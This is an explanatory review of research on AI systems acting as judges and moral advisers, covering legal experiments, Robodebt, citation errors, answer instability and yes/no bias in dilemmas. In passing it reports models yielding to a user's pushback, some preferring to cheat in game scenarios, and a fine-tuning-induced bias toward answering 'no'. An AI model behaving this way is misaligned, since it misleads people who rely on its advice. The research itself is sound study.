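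Posner and Saran also ran the experiment fourteen more times, using seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta at different settings for randomness. In twelve of these runs the model was closer to the students than to the judges, and the other two runs both used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sometimes the model was not very close to either group. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, differed from the students by an average of 33 points and from the judges by about 60. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and one of the GPT-4.1 runs treated the defendant more favorably when he was sympathetic, but Gemini 2.5 Pro at one setting treated him more harshly. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed such cues because its summaries left them out. That explanation does not fit their design, because the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

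### Attempts to make GPT-4o judge like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it forecast 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it discussed the defendant's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. It also stopped responding to the precedent.

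They also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, Lon Fuller's 1949 story in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. It predicted that two of the five would uphold the general's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide, so it could evidently describe other judicial philosophies. But when told to adopt each of them in the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", it cited the realities of modern warfare as further reasons for the result that the precedent supported.

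Telling GPT-4o that it was a subject in a social science experiment changed nothing. Sympathy had a measurable effect only when the prompt asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say this prompt brought it closer to the judges. But as they describe the result, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

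These failures suggest that asking a model to exercise discretion may not work. They do not prove that it cannot work, because they concern a single case and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Posner and Saran think the models may fail because they learn from published opinions and textbooks, which present judges as following the law and rarely record other motives.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

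The second experiment is closer to a judge's ordinary work. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger was badly hurt while her friend was driving, and a court had assessed damages of $750,000 for her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life. Nebraska law allowed the full sum, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other.

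Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The rest sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived, because South Dakota's courts had read it that way. They also varied which friend deserved more sympathy.

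In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same documents to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 chose the legally expected state in all 200 runs. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases, or 52 percent. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5's choices or the judges'.

| Norm | State whose law applies | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
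|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming rule | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota standard | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota standard | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The 52 percent figure is weak evidence about clear rules, because 48 of the 61 judges were working under the standard. Ten of the 13 judges under the rule, or 77 percent, got the expected answer. With so few judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 95 percent. Under the standard, the law seems to have had no effect. Seventeen of 23 judges chose Nebraska when the law pointed to Kansas, and 16 of 25 chose it when the law pointed to Nebraska.

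Results for other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92 percent, GPT-4o in 90 percent, o4-mini in 79 percent and Llama 4 Maverick in 75 percent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed it only half the time, slightly less often than the judges. GPT-4.1 was right in every run under the standard and wrong in every run under the simple Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the friends lived. A clear rule therefore does not guarantee that a particular model will apply it, so an institution would have to test the model it meant to use.

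GPT-5's perfect score also provides very little evidence about its error rate on other disputes, because the 200 runs covered only eight versions of one dispute. If the runs had been independent trials of different disputes, the true error rate would probably be below about 1.5 percent. The experiment removed much of what makes real cases difficult. An earlier judge had already found the facts, both sides had identified the question, and the file contained every source they cited. The human judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult, and less than an hour.

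Small samples probably don't fully explain the weak influence of law on judges. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar war-crimes appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect an effect of precedent. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, found few direct experiments on whether law influences judges and described the measured effect as "puzzlingly weak". These experiments used appeals and disputes that lawyers can argue either way, and none tested a case as clear as an appeal filed four days late.

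### Were the judges wrong or fair?

Klerman and Spamann counted every departure from the expected answer as an error. Posner and Saran used the same measure but doubt it is right, because judges may depart from the law to do justice. The judges' written reasons help to distinguish mistakes from deliberate departures.

Many of the departures were ordinary mistakes. Rodgers moved to another state after the accident, but the South Dakota test depends on where the parties lived when it happened. Of the 26 judges who chose the unexpected state under the standard, 14 overlooked this and wrote that the two friends had different home states. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers. Five of the 14 judges made the mistake in cases where it led to the cap and cost the victim half a million dollars, so a wish to give her full compensation probably doesn't explain all 14 errors.

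Other departures look like attempts at fairness. Only 19 of the 61 judges applied the cap, although the law required it in 28 cases. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), a summary of the same experiment, also reports some bias towards the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a "public policy exception" to avoid the cap. Fourteen state supreme courts have also struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, soon after the experiment ended.

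The Kansas court, however, gave public reasons, based on the right to a jury trial, and its ruling applied to every later plaintiff. None of the 17 judges who avoided the cap under the South Dakota standard mentioned the cap in their opinions. If they avoided it to reach a just result, they did not say so, and the driver who had to pay could not have challenged their real reason on appeal. That seems a serious objection to this kind of fairness, even if the cap was unjust.

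It is also possible that some of these judges did not depart from the law. According to the legal commentary in the file, the parties' shared home state is only "likely" to be the one with the most significant relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. Posner and Saran present this opinion as a reasonable use of discretion, although their appendix lists one of its premises, about how the driver came to live in Nebraska, as a factual error. If the standard allows both answers, those 48 judges were not deciding easy cases, and only the 13 under the Wyoming rule show how judges handle a clear norm.

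The argument from fairness is much weaker in the war-crimes appeal. Remorse is usually a reason for a lighter sentence, but the judges were deciding whether the man was guilty. The sympathetic defendant was also a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of remorse from that of nationality. Posner and Saran note that remorse might suggest a lack of criminal intent, but no judge gave this as a reason.

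They nonetheless reject the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge, because it decided like a law student. In a 2026 lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). That objection is not decisive, because students may be worse than judges at assessing witnesses, running a trial or developing the law, and still be better at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. Three of the 31 judges in the war-crimes experiment also showed poor judgment by voting for the opposite result to the one their own reasons supported.

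Bail decisions in New York raise the same dispute on a larger scale. State law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. As Posner and Saran recount, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that a statistical model of that risk could reduce jailing by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered how serious the charge was. A formalist would say they were defeating the statute, while a realist would say they were protecting the public from a badly drafted one. More accurate prediction cannot settle this dispute, because it is about whether judges had the authority to consider a factor the legislature had left out.

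### When the programmed rule is not the law

The Kansas ruling also exposes a different risk, that a model may rely on outdated law in a case file. Posner and Saran ran their experiment in 2025, six years after the cap had ceased to be law, but kept it in the file so that the model would face the same case as the judges. When they asked GPT-5 whether Kansas had a cap, it relied on the file and said yes. That was correct for the experiment, but in a real court the same answer would have cost a plaintiff $500,000.

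Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens when such an error is built into a system and repeated. The scheme used data matching and arithmetic, not a language model. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The law based these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office often had only a total for a longer period, so the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

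Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year without claiming benefits, then earned nothing in the second half and correctly claimed them. Averaging spreads her income across the year's 26 fortnights at A$500 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would flag her as having concealed earnings and owing money. The government would demand repayment unless she could disprove the debt with old payslips or bank records.

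The system did the division correctly and consistently, but the law did not allow the government to establish debts this way. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

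Most of the decisions would have been easy for an official who had the payslips. The harder step was the earlier one of translating the statute into a calculation, and a mistake there affected every case that used the calculation. Testing whether the program followed its instructions would not have revealed that mistake. Somebody had to compare the instructions with the statute, and the government had to act on the answer. The scheme also made the people affected responsible for finding the errors, although many no longer had the records they needed.

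### Invented cases and misread ones

Language models can invent the law they claim to apply, a risk that Robodebt did not have. Measured rates depend heavily on the model, the question and whether the sources are supplied. Posner and Saran found no invented law in GPT-5's opinions, but they had supplied all the materials. Dahl and colleagues (2024), cited in *Judge AI*, found that general-purpose models that are now several generations old gave false answers to between 58 and 88 percent of legal queries.

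Tools that search a legal database before answering do better. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that between 17 and 33 percent of answers contained either a false statement of law or a source that did not support the claim attached to it. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported in its *Legal AI Report* on legal research that AI systems answered about four in five questions accurately, compared with about seven in ten for lawyers working without AI. An error rate of about one in five is still far too high for a system that decides cases without review.

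Consistency is a separate problem. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whom Posner and Saran cite in *Silicon Formalism*, repeatedly asked several models which side should win in a set of invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even with randomness set to its minimum. Two people with identical cases could therefore get opposite results, and neither would see anything wrong in their own decision.

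Invented citations still reach the courts, and judges have punished lawyers for filing them. These citations are among the easier errors to catch, since a clerk only has to look up the case. Checking whether a real case supports the point a model cites it for takes longer, because someone has to read the judgment.

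## How do judges and AI systems perform when the law leaves the answer open?

Competent lawyers disagree about the answer in a hard case, so researchers cannot measure performance by counting correct answers. They check whether a judge or AI system answers the same question the same way each time, reaches the same result as the court that decided the case, gives good reasons, and ignores irrelevant details.

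### What each measure misses

Consistency is the easiest of these to measure, but a decision-maker can be consistent and still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested how AI systems read contracts, a task with correct answers. In one test, a model gave a different answer only about 2 percent of the time when asked again, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

Agreement with the court is a weak measure when the court itself was divided. A model that agrees with the dissenting judge in a 2–1 appeal is marked wrong, even though an experienced judge reached the same conclusion. Even identifying what a court answered can be hard. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) uses 110 split decisions of the US Supreme Court. Three annotators with legal training recorded whether each opinion answered the central question yes or no. Their agreement was 0.474, where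 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, and a law professor had to settle the differences.

Rating the reasons comes closer to measuring what people want from a judge, but raters disagree too. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) showed two law graduates pairs of arguments for the same side and asked which was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, where about 90 would be expected by chance.

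Resistance to irrelevant influence is the quality that can be tested with the least knowledge of the right answer. If swapping the order of the two sides' arguments changes the winner, the decision process is flawed, whichever side deserved to win. Passing such a test is only weak evidence of good judgment, though, because a system that always ruled for the government would also pass.

### How much judges vary

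Judges can decide similar cases very differently, so they set a low standard of consistency for AI systems to meet. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared decisions in US immigration courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 88 percent of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building to 5 percent. Clerks assigned the cases largely at random, so differences between the applicants cannot plausibly explain the gap. Some of the gap may reflect disagreement about facts, because asylum often depends on whether the judge believes the applicant.

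Sentencing experiments remove differences between cases by giving every judge the same file. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 invented cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three cases. In one fraud case, the average sentence was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein returned to this study in *Noise* (2021). The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average. About half of the variance arose because some judges were generally harsher than others. The rest arose mainly because judges reacted differently to particular cases, which looks more like a disagreement about how much each consideration should count. The study predates the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987, which aimed to reduce such differences.

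If every court used the same AI system, these differences between judges would disappear, but the system's answers might still vary from one run to the next. Where its answers were consistent, any bias would affect everyone, whereas with human judges, an asylum seeker in Miami could be assigned a different one.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how much models' answers vary between runs. They took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three models every question twenty times, with randomness set to its minimum.

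Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. These figures include questions where only one answer in twenty differed, so they overstate the risk that two litigants with identical cases would get opposite results. If a model's answers to a question split 19 to 1, that risk is about 10 percent. If they split 14 to 6, it is 42 percent.

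A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments or interests differently. One question concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which the law allows only if it is no more extensive than necessary, a requirement similar to the necessity step of the proportionality test. Models reached opposite conclusions about whether the restriction met this requirement, and upheld it or struck it down accordingly.

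This result is more worrying than a legal mistake because a reviewer who read only one opinion would find nothing to correct. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child custody case by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. A model's choice is harder to recognise as arbitrary than a coin toss because it comes with respectable reasons, whichever side it favours.

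GPT-4o agreed with the courts 54 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 53 percent and Gemini 1.5 46 percent, about as often as chance would predict. This doesn't show that the models performed badly, because the judges had also split and the summaries presented both sides as equally strong. The models agreed with one another much more often, between 70 and 79 percent of the time. The summaries may have favored one side on some questions, or the models may share a bias because they learned from similar texts. If they do share a bias, asking a second model would be a weaker check than it seems.

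Newer models are probably more consistent. Suttle and Lillis gave 15 contested appeals to several models without the parties' arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their more common answer 89 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for Magistral Small, a small model from Mistral.

AI systems can also vary in which legal issues they identify, before any principles are weighed. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model extract the legal issues from a set of judgments twice, with the same settings. The model found 78 issues in one run and 83 in the other, but only 63 appeared in both. A judge who relied on one list might miss an issue that a second run would have listed.

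### Criminal judgments from 18 countries

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often models err and in which direction. They collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, all with publicly released recordings or footage, and used 128 of them for the evaluation. A model receives the evidence, the statutes that might apply and comparable precedents. It must choose the charge, the type of outcome and the sentence, and give reasons.

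Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. One records what the court decided. A "rigid" judgment applies the matching statute and ignores the circumstances, and an "ungrounded" judgment relies on legal grounds that the record does not support. If a man with no previous convictions stole medicine for his daughter, a rigid judgment would impose the usual sentence for theft without considering why he did it. An ungrounded one might acquit him under a defence that does not exist in that country's law.

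Tu and colleagues then calculate which of the three judgments the model's decision is closest to. The distance between two judgments is

$$\rho = \lambda_d \cdot [d \neq d'] + \lambda_s \cdot \frac{|\log(1+s) - \log(1+s')|}{\log(1+s_{\max})}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the types of outcome, $d$ and $d'$, differ and 0 if they match. The sentences are $s$ and $s'$, the longest sentence in the data is $s_{\max}$, and the two $\lambda$ terms weight each part. Because of the logarithms, the difference between one year and two counts for more than that between ten and eleven. The table gives the number of cases out of 128, calculated from the percentages Tu and colleagues report. Anyone can download and run the open-weight models, while companies sell access to the commercial ones.

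| Model | Type | Closest to court | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded | Exact sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Commercial | 120 | 7 | 1 | 109 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Commercial | 116 | 7 | 5 | 95 |
| Grok 4.6 | Commercial | 115 | 10 | 3 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Commercial | 108 | 15 | 5 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open-weight | 85 | 15 | 28 | 47 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open-weight | 70 | 19 | 39 | 37 |
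| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 44 | 26 | 58 | 23 |

Most of the commercial models' misses went toward the statute's default outcome (39 of 53), while most of the open-weight models' misses landed closest to the ungrounded judgment (125 of 185). The direction is uncertain for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose misses split 7 to 5. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash erred in the same direction as the other two open-weight models despite having roughly ten times as many parameters (304 billion).

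Each commercial model made between 7 and 15 rigid errors, compared with between 15 and 26 for each open-weight model. Rigid errors make up a larger share of the commercial models' errors because these models made far fewer ungrounded errors, not because they are more rigid. Their remaining errors probably affect mostly defendants with unusual circumstances, and a high average score would be weak evidence of how a model treats those defendants.

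The labels also imply more than the distance can show, because it compares only outcomes and sentences, not reasons. A model can be closest to the ungrounded judgment because it chose a similar sentence, even if its argument was different.

GPT-5.6 matched the court's exact sentence in 109 of 128 cases, which is surprising given how far judges differ on identical files. The precedents in the file may have narrowed the range of likely sentences, or the model may have learned about some of these public cases in training. Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names, but a model could still recognise the events. Matching the court also doesn't show that a sentence was right, because another judge might have imposed a different one, and a model that perfectly imitated a biased court would get a perfect score.

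These cases also seem difficult largely because of their facts. Tu and colleagues built JusticeAgent, a system in which separate AI agents establish each element of the offence before another agent applies the law. That last agent also receives notes on how courts have treated similar circumstances. Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the court in 109 cases with this system, compared with 70 without it. Replacing the recordings with written descriptions lowered the system's average score by 24 points, but removing the notes lowered it by only 4.5.

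### Free expression and proportionality

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested balancing more directly, using recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court asks whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law provided for the interference and whether it had a legitimate aim. It then considers proportionality when deciding whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and the relevant national law, and asked it to assess each case and predict the result.

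Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's reasoning with the Court's in 22 cases. The model nearly always went through all four steps, and its thoroughness scores averaged between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on how much guidance the prompt gave. With every prompt, the students found its proportionality analysis the weakest part.

In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, for example, a prison had restricted printouts and photocopies sent to an inmate. The Court accepted that outsiders could hide messages in large bundles of paper and that checking every page would overburden the staff. Published books did not pose the same problem. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point and relied on a Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although a higher court had overturned that finding. Unlike the Court, however, GPT-5.4 had not read the parties' submissions.

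GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the Court's decision in 17 or 18 of the 22 cases. A program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well, because the Court had found a violation in 17 of them. The quality of the model's reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy. The average thoroughness score was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for incorrect ones. A court could not safely treat either a model's prediction record or the quality of its reasoning as evidence of the other.

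Raina and colleagues also asked three AI models to grade the reasoning. These graders agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' scores. The students' scores were an imprecise standard. They usually fell within a point of each other, but nearly all were high, so chance would have produced much of that agreement. The study tested one model on 22 cases, so it cannot show how well AI systems balance rights in general.

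Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested eleven models on invented conflicts between a right and a public interest. They wrote 144 scenarios with GPT-4.1, translated them into seven other languages, and rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models were more willing to endorse restricting rights in Chinese or Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

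Imperfect translation may explain part of that difference, but other irrelevant changes also affected the models' answers. Some models gave noticeably different answers when they had to pick a number instead of writing a paragraph. Telling a model that it was a staunch defender of individual rights, or of government authority, also shifted its answers substantially. An official could therefore influence how a system balanced rights by changing one line of its instructions, which the person affected might never see.

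### How far a better advocate changes the result

An AI judge should be willing to change its answer in response to argument, but it shouldn't always side with the more skilful advocate. Suttle and Lillis tested how argument affects AI judges, using 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments covering both sides of every case. Twenty versions of the same or other models then acted as judges.

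In each trial the judge received one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Because chance determined which advocate represented which side, two equally persuasive advocates should each win half the time. The measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their wins and $n$ is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's share of wins.

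The more persuasive advocate in each pair won between 58 and 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the gap between advocates was widest, the stronger one won between 63 and 91 percent of the time, and between 66 and 79 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Even with these models, a litigant's chances depended heavily on which advocate wrote the argument.

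Part of this influence was legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a point the judge would otherwise miss. Suttle and Lillis had some advocates argue against themselves and gave only one version a summary of the arguments from the real case. That version won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The content of an argument therefore matters to some extent, but the experiment could not separate its effect from that of style. The judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates ranked it last.

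The effect of argument order is easier to assess, because order should make no difference. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 14 to 17 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 to 18 percent. GPT-5-nano, a small model, changed its decision in 58 percent of trials when set to minimal reasoning. It had also seemed one of the hardest judges to persuade, apparently because it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so a low persuadability score does not prove independent judgment.

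People who ask an AI system for advice often have no opponent to argue the other side. Suttle and Lillis simulated this setting by giving models an argument against their earlier conclusions. Claude Haiku 4.5, without extended reasoning, changed its conclusion in 29 percent of trials when given the facts and the argument afresh, but in 88 percent when the same argument came as a user's reply to its own answer. GPT-5.1 was less likely to change its conclusion when the argument came as a user's reply. A judge who argued with some of these models could easily mistake deference to the user for agreement with the argument.

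Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, who may also favour skilful advocates. Courts would need to compare AI systems with human judges to know whether the systems worsen inequality between rich and poor litigants.

### Predicting what people find reasonable

Many legal standards ask what a reasonable person would do or understand. An AI system might help here by predicting what ordinary people think, without weighing anything itself. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested this by using language models to repeat three earlier studies of lay opinion. The models usually answered as invented people with a given age, income and political outlook.

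In the first study, people judged whether someone who had failed to take a precaution was negligent. They were much harsher if they learned that most others took the precaution, but its cost made almost no difference. This contradicts economic accounts of negligence, which treat cost as central. The twelve models showed the same general pattern, but the effect was weaker than in people and not statistically significant in some of them. When the precaution was common, people's ratings rose by about 5 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 2.6 points for the closest of the models playing a character.

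The second study concerned a $2.99 charge hidden in the fine print after a customer had been led to expect no such charge. Lay people were more inclined than lawyers to think a court would enforce the term. Most models came close to the lay average on that question, but only about a third did when asked how far the customer had consented. Arbel counted an answer as close if it fell within one standard deviation of the average, which is a generous threshold.

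In the third study, a customer wanted reward points and did not care what he bought, because he planned to give it to charity. People thought a lie about the points mattered more to him than a lie about what the product was, yet they also thought he had consented more fully when the clerk lied about the points. Most of the nine models Arbel tested failed to reproduce this combination. Some models can apparently predict some lay judgments, but success on one question does not reliably carry over to another.

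Arbel suggests that judges could use such predictions to check their intuitions, and that people who cannot afford a survey or a mock jury could use them to prepare a case. He does not propose letting the predictions decide the case. Models tend to reproduce majority opinion, which is a problem when a standard should account for people whose experience differs from the majority's.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object even to using predictions as evidence of what legal words mean. They discuss an experiment on Hart's rule about vehicles in the park, in which researchers adjusted their questions to ChatGPT until its answers resembled those in an earlier survey. In their view, this only reconstructs a result the researchers had already decided to treat as correct. Someone still has to choose how much context to include in the question, and that choice can determine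 the answer. More fundamentally, they argue that "reasonable" expresses a value judgment, so even a perfect survey could not settle what it requires.

That objection goes too far if it means public opinion is irrelevant, since whether an advertisement misleads people depends partly on how they read it. But it has force in negligence cases. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few owners supplied them. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". An accurate prediction of the trade's opinion would probably have favoured the owners, but Hand would still have had to decide whether the trade's practice was good enough.

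## How do people and AI systems perform in ethical dilemmas?

Ethical dilemmas are harder to score than appeals because no court has published an answer to compare with. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by separating scenarios that have an agreed answer from those that don't. They gave 28 language models 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones, each with two possible actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

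GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, three people checked each one, and the researchers dropped any that a majority found ambiguous. They wrote 100 of the ambiguous scenarios by hand and had another model produce more in the same style. They put every question in six forms, varying the format and the order of the options, and asked each form several times. This let them estimate the probability $p_k$ that a model chooses action $k$, and from that the entropy of its choices:

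$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two actions, entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same one, about 0.7 if it chooses one 80% of the time, and 1 if it chooses each equally often.

Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and split their answers in the ambiguous ones. But in a few clear scenarios about sport and games, at least seven models strongly preferred to cheat, for example by faking a foul in basketball. In the ambiguous scenarios, seven models, including GPT-4, usually favoured one action over the other by about 80 to 20. Four of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed closely with one another and leaned strongly towards refusing to help the mother die. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the models these leanings.

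Someone who asks a model once still gets a single answer, so high entropy is not the same as caution. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) repeated the survey on later models. Many were almost perfect on the clear scenarios, but their answers to the ambiguous ones varied much more with the type of question.

More recent work suggests that models may not disagree most often on the cases people find hardest. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, wrote 60 short medical ethics cases and labelled 17 easy, 35 medium and 8 hard. They asked five models for a yes or no answer to each case, three times. Pairs of models agreed on 75 percent of the easy cases, 81 percent of the medium ones and 80 percent of the hard ones. Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small, fairly old model.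 The other four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all gave the same answer in 45 of the 59 cases that every model answered.

This comparison is weak because it includes only eight hard cases. The scenarios were typically 18 words long, which leaves out most of what people argue about, and nobody on the team was a trained ethicist. The models may also share leanings that lead them to settle a hard case the same way. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten leading models made 29,134 choices between acts linked to different moral values. Acts linked to sanctity got the lowest average rating from all ten models, and acts linked to authority got the highest from eight. The preferences were mild. Under the Elo formula used in chess, the gap between those two averages means that a model would choose authority over sanctity about 57 percent of the time.

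### How the wording changes the answer

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a bias in language models toward answering no. In its example, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A biased model answers no when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping. At least one of those answers must be wrong.

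*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), which covers the experiment, reports that the models favoured "no" in the dilemmas, while people did not. The models also had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would help more people. Both biases reappeared when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday disputes from Reddit.

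The researchers then compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version trained only to predict text did not show the biases, but the version adapted for use as a chatbot did. This adaptation is meant to make the model behave well, but it seems to have made its moral advice less coherent.

Those models are now old, and Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether newer ones have the same problem. The study put 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 1.35 million trials. Its basic method is to ask the same question in two opposite forms, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses an action when endorsing it means answering "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when endorsing it means answering "no". Then

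$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the model's view of the action after cancelling out the effect of the wording, which $b$ measures. A model that endorses the action 90 percent of the time in both forms has $b = 0$ and $z = 0.8$. A model that always answers "no" has $b = -1$ and $z = 0$, so we can't infer its view from its answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91, close to that extreme. Most of the effect came from the word "no" itself and the rest from the answer's position on the page. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary test. But Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and found that this model strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42 on the same scale).

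More reasoning helped some models more than others. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of any kind, while GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards affirming fell to 0.22 but did not disappear. *ABHBench* (2026), which has models act as an android facing dilemmas from a video game, also found that reasoning versions did not consistently do better. Three-quarters of the models it tested behaved differently when the same dilemma came with images as well as text.

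Letting models state their decisions in their own words removed much of the trouble in Huang's study. They then committed to one course about 97 percent of the time, and their decisions largely matched the views Huang had estimated by other methods. A hospital or court that uses a model for advice should therefore avoid asking for a bare yes or no.

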